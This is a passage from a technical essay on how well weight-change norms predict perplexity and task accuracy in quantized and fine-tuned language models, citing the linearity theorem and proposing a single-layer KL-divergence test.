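| OmniQuant | 2 | −0.2% | +1.78 | 3 of 5 |
| SignRound V2 | 2 | −5.1% | +1.83 | 2 of 6 |
| AQLM | about 2 | +5.8% | +0.73 | 5 of 6 |

GPTQ's error rose in five of six models, yet accuracy improved in three. AQLM's error rose in all six, yet accuracy improved in five. Across all the methods, the two measures disagreed in 16 of 29 cases, about as often as expected by chance.

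Some of these disagreements may be noise, because the average accuracy changes for AWQ, GPTQ and AQLM weren't clearly different from zero. OmniQuant gives stronger evidence of disagreement, because accuracy improved in all five of its models, by 1.78 points on average, but error rose in three.

The test also measured error on one kind of text and accuracy on another. Adding question-and-answer text to the calibration set should help a quantizer preserve outputs on questions, perhaps at the expense of general text. The SignRound V2 results fit this explanation. In five models, accuracy rose by 3.86 points on the three tasks chosen for the mixture and by 0.20 points on five tasks left out of it. About 90% of the overall gain remained when the calibration text marked wrong answers as correct, so the models weren't simply learning the answers. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* similarly reports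 that calibrating on code instead of C4 raised a pruned model's coding score by 60%.

Jiang and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against using output error on general text to predict accuracy on particular tasks. Computing the error on held-out questions from those tasks would test the measure more fairly. The measure might still fail to predict accuracy, since a multiple-choice answer changes only when a shift in the outputs is large enough, and in the right direction, to make another option the most likely.

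### When the plain norm is enough

For one kind of weight change, the Frobenius norm predicts perplexity well. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derive the approximation

new perplexity ≈ old perplexity + Σ αₗtₗ²,

where tₗ is ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F for layer l and αₗ is a constant for that layer. The formula applies when the errors are small. If two layers have α values of 2 and 20 and both have a relative change of 10%, they raise perplexity by 0.02 and 0.2. The plain norm is therefore enough to compare two roundings of the same layer, but comparing layers also requires α.

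The formula works for random-like errors because their effects on the loss don't reinforce one another. Near a minimum of the loss, a small change Δ raises it by ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For random-like errors, the products of different entries of Δ average to zero, as they did with C. This leaves ½s² times the sum of H's diagonal, where s² is the variance of an entry. H may be very uneven, but only this sum matters, and it is the same for any random-like error in the layer. C therefore affects α through this sum but doesn't affect which of two roundings is better.

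Malinovskii and colleagues rotate the weights before rounding, which gives the weights a nearly Gaussian distribution and makes the rounding errors more like random noise. They estimate each layer's α by adding Gaussian noise to that layer at 15 strengths and fitting a line to the rise in perplexity against t². For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions were close to the measured perplexity above 3 bits per weight but inaccurate below that.

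They then used the formula to decide how many bits each layer should get. At an average of 3.25 bits, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 6.39, compared with 7.13 for GPTQ and 5.61 for the original model. Most of the gain came from varying the bits between layers, since a version with equal bits everywhere and a comparable rounding grid had a perplexity of 7.11. They chose the bits without using real text, by estimating α from the KL divergence on random tokens. Calibrating on Wikipedia instead improved perplexity only to 6.36.

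The theorem is stated for any quantizer, but it relies on the strong assumption that H is close to a multiple of the identity within each layer. The paper supports this assumption with small samples of H from OPT-125M, in which the diagonal entries are clearly larger than the others. However, small off-diagonal entries can still add up when a change moves thousands of weights in a coordinated way, as in the DPO changes that Shiromani measured.

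GPTQ is a counterexample to the general claim. At 3 bits, it gives far better perplexity than nearest rounding, even though the Frobenius norm of its weight change is at least as large. Malinovskii and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to objectives like GPTQ's.

The plain norm is therefore a reasonable substitute for small, noise-like changes to the same layer. Useful checks are a ratio to random near 1 on several kinds of text and a ratio near 1 between the full and diagonal values. An ordinary fine-tune is unlikely to pass either. Even where the formula works, it predicts perplexity, not ability. In Altaf's test, the real update raised perplexity more than random noise did, yet left the model far better at maths.

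### Testing the number on one layer

To test whether the activation-weighted norm predicts effects on a particular model, anyone with both checkpoints can change one layer at a time and compare the next-token distributions before and after each change.

1. Choose 30 or more layers with a wide range of Frobenius and activation-weighted norms. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 independent points for an 80% chance of success, and layers of one model aren't fully independent.
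2. In the old model, replace one layer's weights with W + aΔW, for a = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Measure the KL divergence from the old model on held-out text of the same kind as the text behind C.
3. Check that the three divergences are roughly in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16. A small change should follow this pattern, because the divergence grows with the square of a. If it doesn't, the change is too large for a quadratic measure to be reliable.
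4. Repeat with random changes that have the same Frobenius norm in that layer, and average over several draws.
5. In the new model, put the old weights back in the same layer and measure the divergence from the new model. If this differs greatly from the result in step 2, the layer's effect depends on changes elsewhere.

The random changes help show where an effect comes from. Suppose the real change has a ratio to random of 1.5 but produces six times the KL divergence of the random changes. Input energy accounts for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 4 must come from what happens after the layer, such as the change acting on sensitive output directions or its effects adding up across tokens. If such factors are large and vary between layers, gradient weighting is worth the extra computation.

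The same experiment could also compare the two norms, which is still missing. It requires several fine-tunes of one base model, measured in the same layer so that the later layers are the same. The invented figures below are for three weight changes, each scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1.

| Fine-tune | Squared activation-weighted norm | KL divergence | KL divided by squared weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
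| Medical chats | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Python code | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 |
| Maths problems | 9 | 0.0080 | 0.0009 |

The KL divergences differ by a factor of 8 even though the Frobenius norms are equal. Dividing the divergences by the squared weighted norm reduces that factor to about 1.4, so the weighted norm would be the better predictor here. If the last column varied as much as the KL column, the weighting would not have improved the prediction.

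To test the part of a weight change that lies in low-variance directions, one can add only that part, ΔW P, to the original weights, where P projects onto those directions. The divergence from the original model should be small on ordinary text. It also needs measuring on rare inputs, where ΔW P may have a much larger effect.

The final check is to measure forgetting and accuracy on the tasks themselves, using the layers or checkpoints where the measures disagree most. An accuracy of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so many single-layer changes will have no visible effect on accuracy even when they are easy to detect with KL divergence. Counting the answers that differ between the two models on the same questions is more sensitive than comparing their total scores.
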